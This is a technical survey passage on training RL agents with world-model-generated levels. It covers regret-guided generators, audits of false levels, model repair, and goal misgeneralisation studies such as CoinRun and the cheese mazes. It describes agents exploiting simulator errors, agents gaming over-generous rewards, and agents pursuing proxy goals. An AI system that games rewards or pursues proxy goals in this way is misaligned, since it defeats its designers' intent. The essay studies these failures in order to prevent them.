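DRED generates levels first and scores them afterwards. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, instead steer the generator while it is producing a level. Their method, ADD, first trains a diffusion model on random levels. At each denoising step, it then nudges the unfinished level in the direction that raises the agent's estimated regret. The aim is to draw levels from the distribution

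$$\Lambda(\theta) \propto u(\theta)\, e^{\,\omega\,\text{Regret}(\theta)}$$

where u gives every level the same probability and ω is the guidance weight. At ω = 0 the levels are random, and as ω grows the generator concentrates on those with the highest regret. This distribution maximises average regret plus 1/ω times the entropy, a measure of how widely the levels are spread.

ADD steers its diffusion model by estimating how a small change to the level would change regret. To do this, it trains an *environment critic*, a network that predicts the distribution of returns the agent will get on a level. Estimated regret is the average of the best few predicted returns minus the overall average. On the earlier level where the model produces a success, worth 0.9, at random in half the runs, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, the same as for a real weakness. Rare flukes raise the estimate less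 than they do with MaxMC. If the model produces a success in 1% of runs and "the best few" means the top 10%, the estimate is 0.08, compared with 0.89 for MaxMC.

Chung and colleagues report that ADD agents generalised better than agents from earlier methods, in mazes and in a simulation of a two-legged walker on rough ground. However, the entropy term keeps the levels varied without making them realistic, because u covers every level the simulator allows. In the moss-and-lava task, most of those levels would be the kind of random maze that produced poor agents.

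A designer who wants realism could replace u with a distribution p fitted to real levels, as in DRED. The guidance weight then sets the balance between realism and difficulty. This combination seems to be untested, but its behaviour can be roughly estimated from the formula. Suppose ordinary levels have a regret of 0.3 and false levels have an in-model regret of 0.8. The table shows the share of false levels after guidance for a loose generator and a closely fitted one, which produce 2% and 0.01% false levels respectively without guidance.

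| Guidance weight ω | Loose generator | Closely fitted generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 69% |

With these numbers, each tenfold cut in the unguided share of false levels lets the designer raise ω by about 4.6 without increasing the share of false levels. A good fit to the data therefore allows some extra difficulty, but if the generator still gives false levels any probability, strong enough guidance will make them common again. The critic adds a further risk because guidance also favours levels whose regret the critic overestimates.

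Generated levels can also be kept within hard limits. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* restricts a diffusion model to environments that satisfy given constraints and guides it toward layouts in which a team of agents performs well, so it does not test regret as an objective.

### Correcting how often levels appear

Selecting levels by score can distort training even when every level is real. Garcin and colleagues compared PLR with random sampling over the same 200 levels of the Procgen game Miner. PLR lowered the agents' average score across those levels from 12.6 to 11.3.

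Jiang and colleagues, who ran the black-ice experiment described earlier, call this kind of distortion *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. The effect can be large when the agent can't identify ice for certain. Suppose 1% of road sections are icy, and that an icy section looks wet 80% of the time and a dry one 10%. By Bayes' rule, a section that looks wet has a 7.5% chance of being icy. If the generator makes half the sections icy, that chance rises to 89%, and the agent learns to brake on every section that looks wet.

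The team's remedy in their fruit experiment was to draw the hidden condition at its true rate, a method they call *naive grounding*. It works well when the hidden condition affects only the final reward, as it did in that experiment.

In the icy road example, SAMPLR would still let the agent practice on ice but would correct what it learns about how often ice occurs. On the first wet patch, 7.5% of the outcomes the agent learns from would involve ice, however often the generator chooses ice.

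In a world model, the designer could estimate the true odds from the recordings if they reflect the conditions the agent will face. SAMPLR also needs at least one real level that could have produced what the agent has seen. If the world model lets the agent move halfway through a solid wall, no real level could have produced that, and the calculation divides by zero, so the designer should discard the rest of the episode.

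Naive grounding is easier to apply. The generator chooses a start state, and the world model draws new random numbers each time the agent returns to it. Storing whole imagined episodes removes this grounding, because the generator then selects the random outcomes along with the start state. Treating each random seed as a separate level has the same effect, which is reasonable when the seed determines terrain the agent can see, but not when it determines conditions hidden from the agent.

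### Checking that a level can be solved

Some environment design methods already include a solvability check. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes PAIRED's antagonist as limiting the generator to environments the antagonist can complete. DRED's filter uses the agent for the same purpose. Both checks test whether a policy succeeds in the simulator, so in a world model they would accept a level that the policy solved by walking through a wall.

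A check that does not use the world model's dynamics is stronger. In a maze game, the designer knows that walls are solid, so a program can read the positions of the walls, start and goal from the first frame and search for the shortest route. If no route exists, the designer rejects the level. If a policy reaches the goal in fewer steps than the shortest route, the world model has simulated a move that the game does not allow.

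The search also gives the true best return, which can replace the reference policy's return in the regret estimate. In the earlier example, the agent earned 0.6 by the ordinary route, while a false shortcut made 0.95 look possible. Using the true best return of 0.6 lowers the estimated regret from 0.35 to 0. The agent's own return can still be wrong. When the model wrongly closes the agent's usual detour, the estimated regret stays at 0.9, although the true regret is 0.5.

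This check suits games with simple rules and a fully visible layout. It is less suited to CoinRun, where only part of the terrain is visible, or to robot grasping, where no short program can determine whether a hand could grasp a particular cup.

### Levels written as code

A designer who can state a game's rules may not need a world model to run its levels. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes levels as Python programs, and an ordinary game engine executes them. The method, DiCode, trains agents for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters on successively deeper floors.

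DiCode bases each new level on an existing one that the agent solves at least half the time. The existing level must also either have no offspring yet or have offspring that the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these candidates, DiCode favours levels with high learnability. A language model receives the chosen level's description and the agent's success rates on that level and in the full game. It describes a suitable next level and then writes the code, which can set the map, the starting equipment, the goal and some of the rules. A short trial run removes programs that crash, and about 60% pass. The full game always makes up 20% of training.

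After two billion game steps, DiCode agents averaged a return of 48.55 over eight runs. The best alternative, ordinary training on the full game with no curriculum, averaged 41.59. DiCode agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second floor below ground in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while the other methods scored 0% on both.

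These gains depended on fitting the levels to the agent. When the language model could choose only the goal, the average return was 42.82. When it received no information about the agent or the earlier level, the return was 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum. The comparison used equal numbers of game steps, but DiCode took about 32 hours per run and ordinary training about 9. Much of the difference came from recompiling the simulator for each new set of levels.

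Because the engine executes the rules, a wall can't become passable through a prediction error, but the rules may still differ from those of the target. DiCode's programs can change how fast health recovers or how much damage monsters do. In one of the starting levels, written before training, the agent recovers health five times faster than normal, so it could learn to fight zombies recklessly. Training partly in the full game limits such habits, but this isn't possible for a designer who uses a world model because no exact simulator exists. An approximate engine, such as a physics simulator for a robot, would replace the world model's errors with its own, but these are usually easier to inspect because an engineer can read the code and measure the friction.

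The trial run also misses mistakes that don't cause a crash. If a program sets the goal of collecting coal but puts the coal out of reach, the agent never succeeds, learnability stays at 0, and replay gives the level low priority. Levels decided by chance can score high on learnability, so the paper suggests also tracking how fast the success rate changes. In a world model, this would remove those levels but not levels where the model always lets the agent pass through a wall, because the agent's success rate improves on the wall levels.

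DiCode chooses levels by learnability, so its results don't show how a regret-seeking code generator would behave. Such a generator could still find bugs in the engine.

### Choosing a constraint

| Constraint | What it rules out | What it lets through | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start states from recordings only | Impossible layouts at the start | Later errors in dynamics and rewards; levels that appear too often | Recordings of the real environment |
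| Learned level distribution | Most layouts unlike the known ones | Impossible layouts that look ordinary, especially under strong guidance; later errors | A sample of real levels (512 in DRED) |
| Solvability check by a policy in the model | Levels that the policy can't solve in the model | Levels that the policy solves through a model error | A capable policy, but no further real data |
| Solvability check by a separate program | Enclosed goals and routes through walls | False rewards; errors that make the agent fail | The full layout and the real rules |
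| Levels written as code | Hallucinated dynamics and rewards | Rules unlike the real ones; coding mistakes | An engine, and preferably the real environment for part of training |

The first two constraints apply only to an episode's start state, and the model can still make errors after a plausible start. If it has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, independently of the other steps, then 20% of 22-step episodes and 87% of 200-step episodes contain at least one, even if every start state is real. For a first system built on a world model, recorded start states and short episodes are the safest choice. The designer can then gradually add generated start states, as DRED does, and stop if the agent's results in the real environment get worse.

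## Checking levels in the real environment and repairing the model

If an agent starts doing worse in the real environment, the designer can't tell from that alone which levels caused it. To find out directly, the designer can rebuild some of the generator's levels in the real environment and measure regret there. If the world model learned from a game or a physics simulator, that software counts as the real environment. These runs also produce recordings from places where the model is wrong, which are useful for repairing it.

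### Auditing the highest-rated levels

Suppose the generator keeps a list of its 500 highest-rated levels. An audit could go like this:

1. Decide beforehand what counts as false, for example an in-model regret of at least 0.3 and a real regret below 0.1.
2. Draw 50 levels from the list at random. Picking the ones that look odd would exaggerate the problem.
3. Rebuild each level. In a game this means loading the saved state behind a recorded frame, and on a robot it means putting the objects back by hand.
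4. Run the agent and the reference policy several times in the model and in the real environment, and calculate regret in both.
5. Where the regret disappears, record which return changed. Then replay the model's episode in the real environment, action by action, to find the step where the two separate.

If the reference policy does worse in the real environment than in the model, it was probably relying on a shortcut or reward that exists only in the model. If the agent does better in the real environment, the model probably contains an obstacle that doesn't really exist.

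Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, built a tool that does this kind of replay for a battle game between two teams of five heroes. It starts the game and the world model from the same state and gives both the same actions for all ten heroes, so any difference is the model's error. In one stretch of 300 time steps, heroes used abilities 269 times in the model and 95 times in the real game.

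A reference policy trained inside the model may fail in the real environment because it relies on tricks it learned in the model. The measured real regret will then be too low, and a level that exposes a real weakness could be wrongly counted as false. The designer should therefore run at least one other policy, preferably one trained on real experience, and compute real regret from the best return that any of the policies achieves.

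Twenty runs per policy on each of 50 levels come to 2,000 real episodes, which is easy for a Procgen game but far too many for most robots. Even with 20 runs, the difference between the two policies' success rates on a level has a standard error of up to 0.16, so borderline levels need more. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used only five real runs per task and policy. Five runs are too few to classify any individual level, but over 50 levels they estimate the difference in average success to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to show whether most of the regret is real.

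*RoboScape* (2025) notes that a simulator reports success directly, but a person has to judge success in a world model's video. To score the agent in the world model, an audit should use the same reward as the generator, because that reward put the level on the list. A person can watch the video afterwards, and if they disagree with the reward, the error is in the reward predictor.

### Which returns the models get wrong

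Robotics researchers already make part of this comparison when they use world models to evaluate policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in the LIBERO simulator and in two world models. Success rates in its own model were within 7 percentage points of the simulator's for every policy. The other model, a general video model fine-tuned on LIBERO, underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, giving the best one 66.7% instead of 85%. If that policy were the reference for measuring a weak agent's regret, and the model estimated the weak agent's success rate correctly, in-model regret would be 18 points too low.

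Other models overestimate weak policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the models used for comparison showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. According to the fitted line, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that always succeeds would still look perfect, which also lowers regret. One of the models in *Compression Forcing* (2026) scored the weaker of two versions of a robot policy above the stronger one, which would reverse the sign of regret.

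So a generator in these models would miss some real weaknesses, and an audit of its highest-scoring levels would not reveal them. But people chose the starting states in all three studies, and a model that closely matches reality on ordinary starts can still fail on the ones a generator selects. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing a learned simulator under heavy optimisation to see whether a policy can exploit faulty contacts, rewards or episode endings. Auditing the generator's highest-scoring levels extends this test to whether the choice of level exploits the model's errors.

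### What 12 false levels in 50 can show

Suppose 12 of the 50 levels turn out to be false. The best estimate for the whole list is 24%, but another sample would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for a share $\hat p$ in a sample of n:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 14% to 37%. That is enough to conclude that the list has a serious problem, but too wide to tell whether a new penalty has cut the share from 24% to 18%. A sample of 200 with the same share would narrow the range to about 19% to 30%. If none of the 50 levels were false, the true share could still be as high as 7%.

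The designer also needs a comparison group, because 24% may be how often the model is wrong on any level. If 50 levels drawn without regard to score contain one false level, the range for random levels is 0.4% to 10%. That range doesn't overlap with the 14% to 37% for the selected levels, so selecting by score is concentrating the errors.

False levels may make up a different share of training than of the list, because most methods replay some levels more often than others. The designer can estimate their share of training by sampling levels in proportion to how often the agent plays them. If ACCEL produced ten of the 12 false levels by editing one faulty parent, the estimate still holds for the current list but is weak evidence of what the generator will produce next.

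An audit goes out of date quickly because the agent and the list both change. The old sample also stops being a fair test once the designer has used it to repair the model or tune a penalty. In Kieto's experiment, for example, the policy that looked best before the main training loop won 45% of games on the random seeds used to choose it, but 34% on seeds not used for any choice.

In the same experiment, the agent's real performance could collapse between widely spaced audits. Its wins fell from about 30 games in 60 to between zero and eight within four to six training updates. None of the measures taken inside the model tracked the collapse closely; their correlations with real wins were at most 0.37 in absolute value. The agent was learning to avoid fights because the model rewarded avoidance too generously. A designer could run a small test in the real environment after every update, as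 Kieto did with 60 games per side, and do a full audit when the result drops.

The sample should include levels that the agent appears to have mastered. Once the agent learns to exploit a model error, such as the earlier false wall, the generator drops the level, so an audit of the top 500 levels would not find the error.

### Using the search to find the model's errors

A generator that keeps finding the model's errors hinders the agent's training, but those errors can be used to improve the model. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find policies that earned artificially high returns in the world model, ran those policies on the real robot, and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. They did this seven times for a humanoid robot learning to lift a box by its handle, adding 4.4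 hours of data to 16.5 hours of ordinary play. Their ablations test other parts of the method, so it is unclear whether 4.4 more hours of ordinary play would have helped as much.

That search varied only the robot's behaviour. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter et al.) introduces WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), which also chooses the environment. The agent first explores without a task, and the world model learns from the recordings. Developers then supply rewards, such as for walking or sorting blocks, and train a policy for each task inside the model. The aim is a world model whose policies have the lowest possible worst-case real regret across all environments and reward functions.

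The earlier transfer bound depended on the model's error along the paths of two policies, the truly best one and the one that is best in the model. Before anyone has chosen a task, neither policy is known. Rigter and colleagues replace both with an exploration policy that seeks out the largest average error, $\epsilon_{\text{expl}}$. Neither of the two original averages can exceed it, so for every reward function

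$$\text{real regret} \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_{\text{expl}}$$

At γ = 0.9 the factor is 360. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 10, and an average error of 0.028 already makes the bound useless. The proof is loose by a factor of two because returns can't be negative, so a factor of 180 would also be valid. The bound is therefore no guarantee in practice, but it does suggest that the worst regret can be lowered by collecting data from the real environment in the places where the model's error is largest.

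WAKER can't measure that error directly, so it uses the disagreement among ten networks that predict the next latent state. It keeps a running average for each environment setting θ it has tried. One time in five it picks a setting at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability

$$P(\theta) \propto e^{\,d_\theta/\eta}$$

where $d_\theta$ is the average disagreement, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across settings. At the chosen η of 1, a setting one standard deviation above the mean is 2.7 times as likely as an average one. The exploration policy then plays an episode in the real environment with that setting, and the world model trains on the recording. A variant, WAKER-R, favours settings where disagreement is falling fastest instead of those where it is highest (WAKER-M).

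The "real" environments in the experiments were simulators. In two, a walking or hopping robot crossed uneven ground with bumps of varying height and spacing. In the other two, a simple robot or a small car pushed coloured blocks to goal areas, and the size of the arena and the number and colours of the blocks varied. On the worst 10 of 100 random environments, the simple robot completed 71% of the block sorting with WAKER-M and 40% with random choice of environment. The car completed 89% and 67%.

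The next table covers environments outside the training range, with one more block, steeper ground, or stairs. The block rows give the share of blocks in the right place and the other rows give rewards, averaged over several tasks and five runs. The methods in the last two columns require an expert to say which environments are hardest. "Mostly hardest" draws 80% of its environments from the hardest kind and the rest at random.

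| Unfamiliar environment | WAKER-M | Random | Hardest only | Mostly hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, extra block | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Car, extra block | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Walker, steep ground | 660 | 603 | 665 | 674 |
| Walker, stairs | 666 | 623 | 642 | 684 |
| Hopper, steep ground | 322 | 260 | 297 | 300 |
| Hopper, stairs | 398 | 404 | 334 | 396 |

WAKER-M beat random choice in five of the six rows and roughly matched the expert's mixture without using expert knowledge. A fourth baseline, which gradually widened the range of environments, did about as well as random choice. Training only on the hardest environment gave respectable results in these rows, but on the worst 10 of 100 random environments it completed 24% of the block sorting, less than random choice. A designer who collects data where the model is worst should therefore also collect some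 data at random.

WAKER prioritizes environments where the world model's estimated error is high, and these same environments cause trouble for a regret-seeking generator. WAKER then collects real data in them, which improves the model, lowers the estimated error and so reduces their priority. If the model is frozen, training changes only the agent and the error remains.

WAKER needs an environment whose settings the designer can change, and a lot of time in it. Each model used between 7.4 and 8.2 million real steps, which would take a robot acting ten times a second more than 200 hours. WAKER also relies on disagreement among its ten networks, so it can miss errors they all share. A regret-seeking generator could find some of those errors, because it keeps any level with a high score, whether or not the networks disagree. A sensible approach would divide real episodes among levels with high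 in-model regret, levels with high disagreement and random levels. No one seems to have tested this, although data collection guided by hallucination detectors, described earlier, follows a similar idea.

### Frozen and updated models

A frozen world model becomes less accurate for an agent as that agent changes. *ObsSpec* (2026) measured this for a language agent that calls software tools, with a small world model predicting what the tools return. One copy of the world model stopped learning after 100 steps of the agent's training. It was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than an updated copy at step 200 and 9.1 points less at step 500.

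New data helps more when it comes from the changed agent than when the same amount comes from the old one. In the *WoVR* experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained robot policies on two groups of LIBERO tasks, using a world model based on 1,500 recordings of the original policy. The average success rate was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Before the model was updated with the improved policy's recordings, success in the model kept rising while real success lagged behind.

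The evidence from real robots is thinner. In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pull wooden blocks out of a tower without toppling it. It succeeded in 69.3% of 150 trials with an updated world model and in 64.7% with a frozen one. That seven-trial difference could easily be chance. But the robot touched the right block clearly more often with the updated model, in 89% of trials compared with 79%.

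Updates don't correct everything. Kieto's original model predicted the rate at which towers fall accurately on its training data, but on the final agent's own games it predicted 1.79 times too many. Updating brought this to within 16% of the true rate, and with the training method unchanged, the updated model was worth 9.2 percentage points of real wins (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7). But the model reproduced only 17% of the stuns in real games, and its heroes died far too rarely. The agent ended up winning 70% of its games on one side of the map by taking towers, with almost no coordinated fighting. (On the other side it won none, and neither did the game's built-in opponent when it played itself.)

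The amount of real-world data and computing required varies widely. Kieto's loop used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the agent. Luo and colleagues needed only one robot for about eight hours, but also 48 high-end graphics processors. Collecting data with a policy that exploits the model's errors can also be dangerous, because an agent that has learned to walk through walls in the model will try to do the same in the real environment.

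Repair can also lag behind the generator. An error has to produce a level, the level has to be tested in the real environment, the model has to train on the result, and the generator has to rescore its list. Some delay is built into the software. In *Rollback*, each search for better actions keeps the version of the world model it started with, even if a newer one arrives, so that its results stay comparable.

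If the generator finds five new false levels an hour and each stays on the list for eight hours before a repair removes it, the list holds about 40 at any time. Cutting the delay to one hour reduces this to five, without making the model any better. The alternative is to let the generator propose fewer new levels between repairs.

Kieto's collapses happened even though the world model trained continuously on the agent's latest games and released a new version about every seven minutes. Training became stable only after two changes to how the agent was trained: removing a penalty for dying, which had encouraged it to avoid fights, and adding a penalty for moving away from the version that had performed best in real games so far. Updating the model was useful, but it was still necessary to limit how fast the agent could change.

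Repairing the model can let the agent unlearn habits it picked up from false levels, which deleting those levels does not do. If the designer deletes the level with the false wall, the agent keeps its habit of walking into the wall. Once the model learns that the wall is solid, the agent's return on that level drops to 0 inside the model, and the level's regret rises to 0.6. The generator then brings the level back for the agent to train on. This works only if the generator still has the level and rescores it after each update.

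### Levels with no real counterpart

None of this is possible for an icy street generated from a text prompt, because there is no real environment in which to run the agent. The designer has to combine weaker checks instead.

A second world model, trained on different data, can show whether a level's regret depends on the first model's peculiarities. It needs to start from the same opening image, because the prompt alone would produce a different street. Its agreement is less informative the more often it repeats the first model's errors. Suppose 24% of the levels are false and the second model confirms 90% of the good ones. If it also confirms 30% of the false ones, they make up about 10% of the confirmed levels; if it confirms 80%, they make up about 22%. A designer can measure these rates on levels that have a real counterpart, but the rates may differ in invented worlds.

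Different world models may share errors. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), two world models of different design, trained on the same large collection of robot recordings, tended to underestimate how well policies would do. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* instead made the tasks too easy. Agreement between models like these can't show whether a level is real.

In a physics engine, a car can't pass through a wall just because the pixels look right. But someone has to convert the generated street into shapes, weights and surfaces, and guess how slippery the ice is if the prompt doesn't specify it. The engineer can run the agent and the reference policy at several plausible levels of grip. If the agent does worse than the reference policy at all of them, the weakness probably doesn't depend on the guess. This works less well for things that engines simulate poorly, such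 as the gravel bags and T-shirt folding that Amigo and colleagues mention.

People can notice when a door leads somewhere different on the second visit, or when a reward arrives before the task is finished, but they are worse at judging whether an action would have worked. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) gives an example where the world model shows a robot lifting a cup and emptying it, but the same actions fail to pick it up in the simulator. Someone who saw only the generated video would have counted this as a success. It helps if people can act in the world model as well as watch it. Amigo and colleagues used virtual-reality headsets to explore their world models and find regions the models predicted badly, then collected real data there.

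The remaining option is to test the agent instead of the level. The designer trains one agent with the invented streets and one without, then compares them in real driving or a trusted simulator. *Imagined Autocurricula* reports transfer results of this kind, which show that the selected levels helped overall but not which ones were false. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 65% requires about 1,500 test episodes per agent, and each method needs several training runs to rule out a lucky one. The comparison also doesn't measure performance in situations missing from the test, and rare situations are often the reason for inventing levels.

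## Whether such training can reduce goal misgeneralisation

Some rare levels matter because they reveal which goal an agent has learned. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

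Their best-known example is CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved it to random reachable places, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout (10 for the coin, 0 for everything else). On the training levels, running right earned as much as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

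An agent that ignores the coin often touches it by accident, so a success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the trained agent was simply better at staying alive.

### Why minimax regret should help

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that selecting levels by regret can prevent goal misgeneralisation. A level separates the intended goal from a *proxy goal*, such as running to the right-hand end, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal. When the intended goal is to collect a coin, a level with the coin halfway along separates the two goals, but a level with the coin at the end doesn't.

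Suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals, and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that fails all of those levels and is perfect on the rest loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return can therefore produce this agent. The same agent could fail on every level in a deployment where all levels separate the goals.

The first theorem generalises the example. If the share of separating levels, α, is at most the training tolerance ε, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the proxy in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

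Worst-case regret doesn't shrink when a level is rare. If the agent runs past a coin worth 0.9, its regret on that level is 0.9, whether the level makes up 1% of training or a millionth. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum satisfies

$$R(\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every level } \theta$$

Its average return is therefore within ε of the best on any mix of levels, including one made up entirely of levels with misplaced coins. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best on every mix must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

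If the generator finds only approximately the worst levels, its shortfall adds to ε. A larger problem is that some regret may be unavoidable when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. The bound then becomes ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret under the minimax level mix minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. A world model can increase g by generating levels that force the agent to guess, like the earlier one with the phantom coin. With two doors and a coin worth 1, no agent can get its regret below 0.5. In a deployment without such doors, g would be 0.5, and an agent could ignore about half of the misplaced coins and still satisfy the bound.

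### Results in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in exact simulators. In each game a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze:

| Game | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish |
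| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

Only cheese and opened chests earned a reward. The team varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on separating levels. They compared random sampling with Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL. For the best return on a level, each regret-based method used either the highest return so far or the exact value, which a program calculated from the layout.

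Agents trained with random sampling pursued the proxy unless separating levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents that pursued the proxy did well on ordinary levels and kept reaching the corner or the dish on separating ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were separating levels, and some did so at lower shares. They did this by selecting separating levels far more often than those levels occurred. ACCEL with the exact best return did well in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

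Regret-based runs took up to twice as long because the methods need extra episodes to score levels. But training longer on random levels did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret-based agents did after 200 million.

The practical methods fell short of the theory. All of them were worse at preventing goal misgeneralisation when separating levels were rarer, because a generator can't replay a level it has never drawn. In the main comparison, ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese, so it couldn't create separating levels when there were none to start with. When the team allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even in that case.

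The other shortfall came from estimating regret. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the highest return so far underestimated the best possible return. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

The results also depend on how easily an agent picks up the proxy. The team had deliberately shown the dish in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When both had one channel, even random sampling did fairly well at low shares. The 1% and 10% thresholds therefore can't serve as targets outside these games.

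### A misplaced coin in a world model

Abdel Sadek and colleagues list world models as one place where a designer could train an agent on separating levels. They assume the designer can produce these levels and has a reliable reward for the intended goal on them, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. No one appears to have tested their argument in a learned simulator.

The closest experiment, in *Imagined Autocurricula*, can't establish whether such training can reduce goal misgeneralisation. It includes CoinRun, and in the standard game the coin always appears at the far right, according to the paper that introduced CoinRun, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agents' scores on new standard levels therefore don't show whether they had learned to seek the coin or to run right.

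A generator that only picks recorded start states has almost no separating levels to choose from in this game. The designer could make some by editing the recordings, for example by painting the coin onto a ledge halfway along the level and erasing it from the end. The designer would have to make the edit in all four frames that IMAC's world model takes as input.

The model then has to keep the coin on the ledge. Because coins stand beside the right-hand wall in its training data, it might remove the coin from the ledge and draw one at the end of the level, as Hansen and Wang's model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one.

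Even if the world model generates the right picture, it may predict the wrong reward. In these recordings, rewards occur only when the character is both touching the coin and standing close to the wall, so a reward predictor trained on them could have learned to respond to either. Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in CoinRun, where the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, learned to value a location instead of the coin. Disagreement among IMAC's ten reward heads might not reveal the mistake, since all ten learned from the same ambiguous examples.

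In the made-up numbers below, a reward halfway along the level is worth 0.95 and one at the end is worth 0.9. Touching the coin ends the episode.

| What the world model does | Regret of an agent that runs to the end | Regret of an agent that seeks the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts everything correctly | 0.95 | 0 |
| Redraws the coin at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the coin but rewards only reaching the end | 0 | 0.9 |
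| Keeps the coin and rewards both | 0.05 | 0 |

If the world model redraws the coin in its usual place, the level becomes an ordinary one, which wastes the edit but does no further harm. If the model instead rewards only reaching the end, the result is much worse, because the agent with the right goal now has the high regret. The generator would keep selecting the level until the agent learned to ignore the coin. Training meant to correct the goal would then teach the proxy, while all the measurements inside the model improved.

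I inferred this example from how the parts work, and nobody has measured how often each row occurs. A designer could measure this with little work by editing a hundred recorded frames, running one policy that goes to the coin and another that goes to the end, and recording when the model gives a reward.

If the reward predictor is at fault, the designer can replace it. In CoinRun, a short program could check whether the character overlaps the coin in the generated frame. For tasks that no program can score, people could label imagined episodes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested this approach with simulated users in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, searches for imagined behaviour that would be informative to label, including behaviour that the current reward model scores suspiciously high. In a navigation task with a trap that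 training episodes rarely reached, the resulting agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. Neither a program nor human labels can correct the reward if the world model has erased the coin from the imagined episode.

### Finding the regret

Suppose the model and the reward are both correct, so an agent that runs past the coin has a regret of 0.95. The generator's score for that level can still be low. If the agent's value function predicts a reward at the end of the level and none arrives, the error is negative and adds nothing to positive value loss. Learnability is also zero if the agent never succeeds, and MaxMC stays low until the agent has touched the coin at least once. These scores may work in CoinRun, where the agent touches the coin by accident often enough, but they may not in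 a task like Keys and Chests.

PAIRED has a different weakness, because its antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist and can learn the same proxy. If both run past the coin, the gap between their returns is zero, so PAIRED estimates no regret. FARR avoids this by training a fresh policy on each level, where only the coin gives reward, but that policy would also find any false reward at the end of the level. When a program can read the layout, as in the maze experiments, it is better to calculate the best return directly.

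### The conflict with realism constraints

Misplaced coins are by definition rare in the recordings, so the model's uncertainty about them is likely to be high. The uncertainty constraints described earlier may therefore remove the levels this method needs. Suppose 1% of proposed levels separate the goals, and a filter rejects 90% of those and 10% of the others. The share of levels that separate the goals then falls to about 0.11%. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at a 1% share, but only some might work at 0.11%.

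A stricter filter could bring the share to zero. Regret then can't help, because an agent that runs right has no regret on any remaining level and so counts as a perfect minimax regret policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training for one may produce a capable agent that pursues the other.

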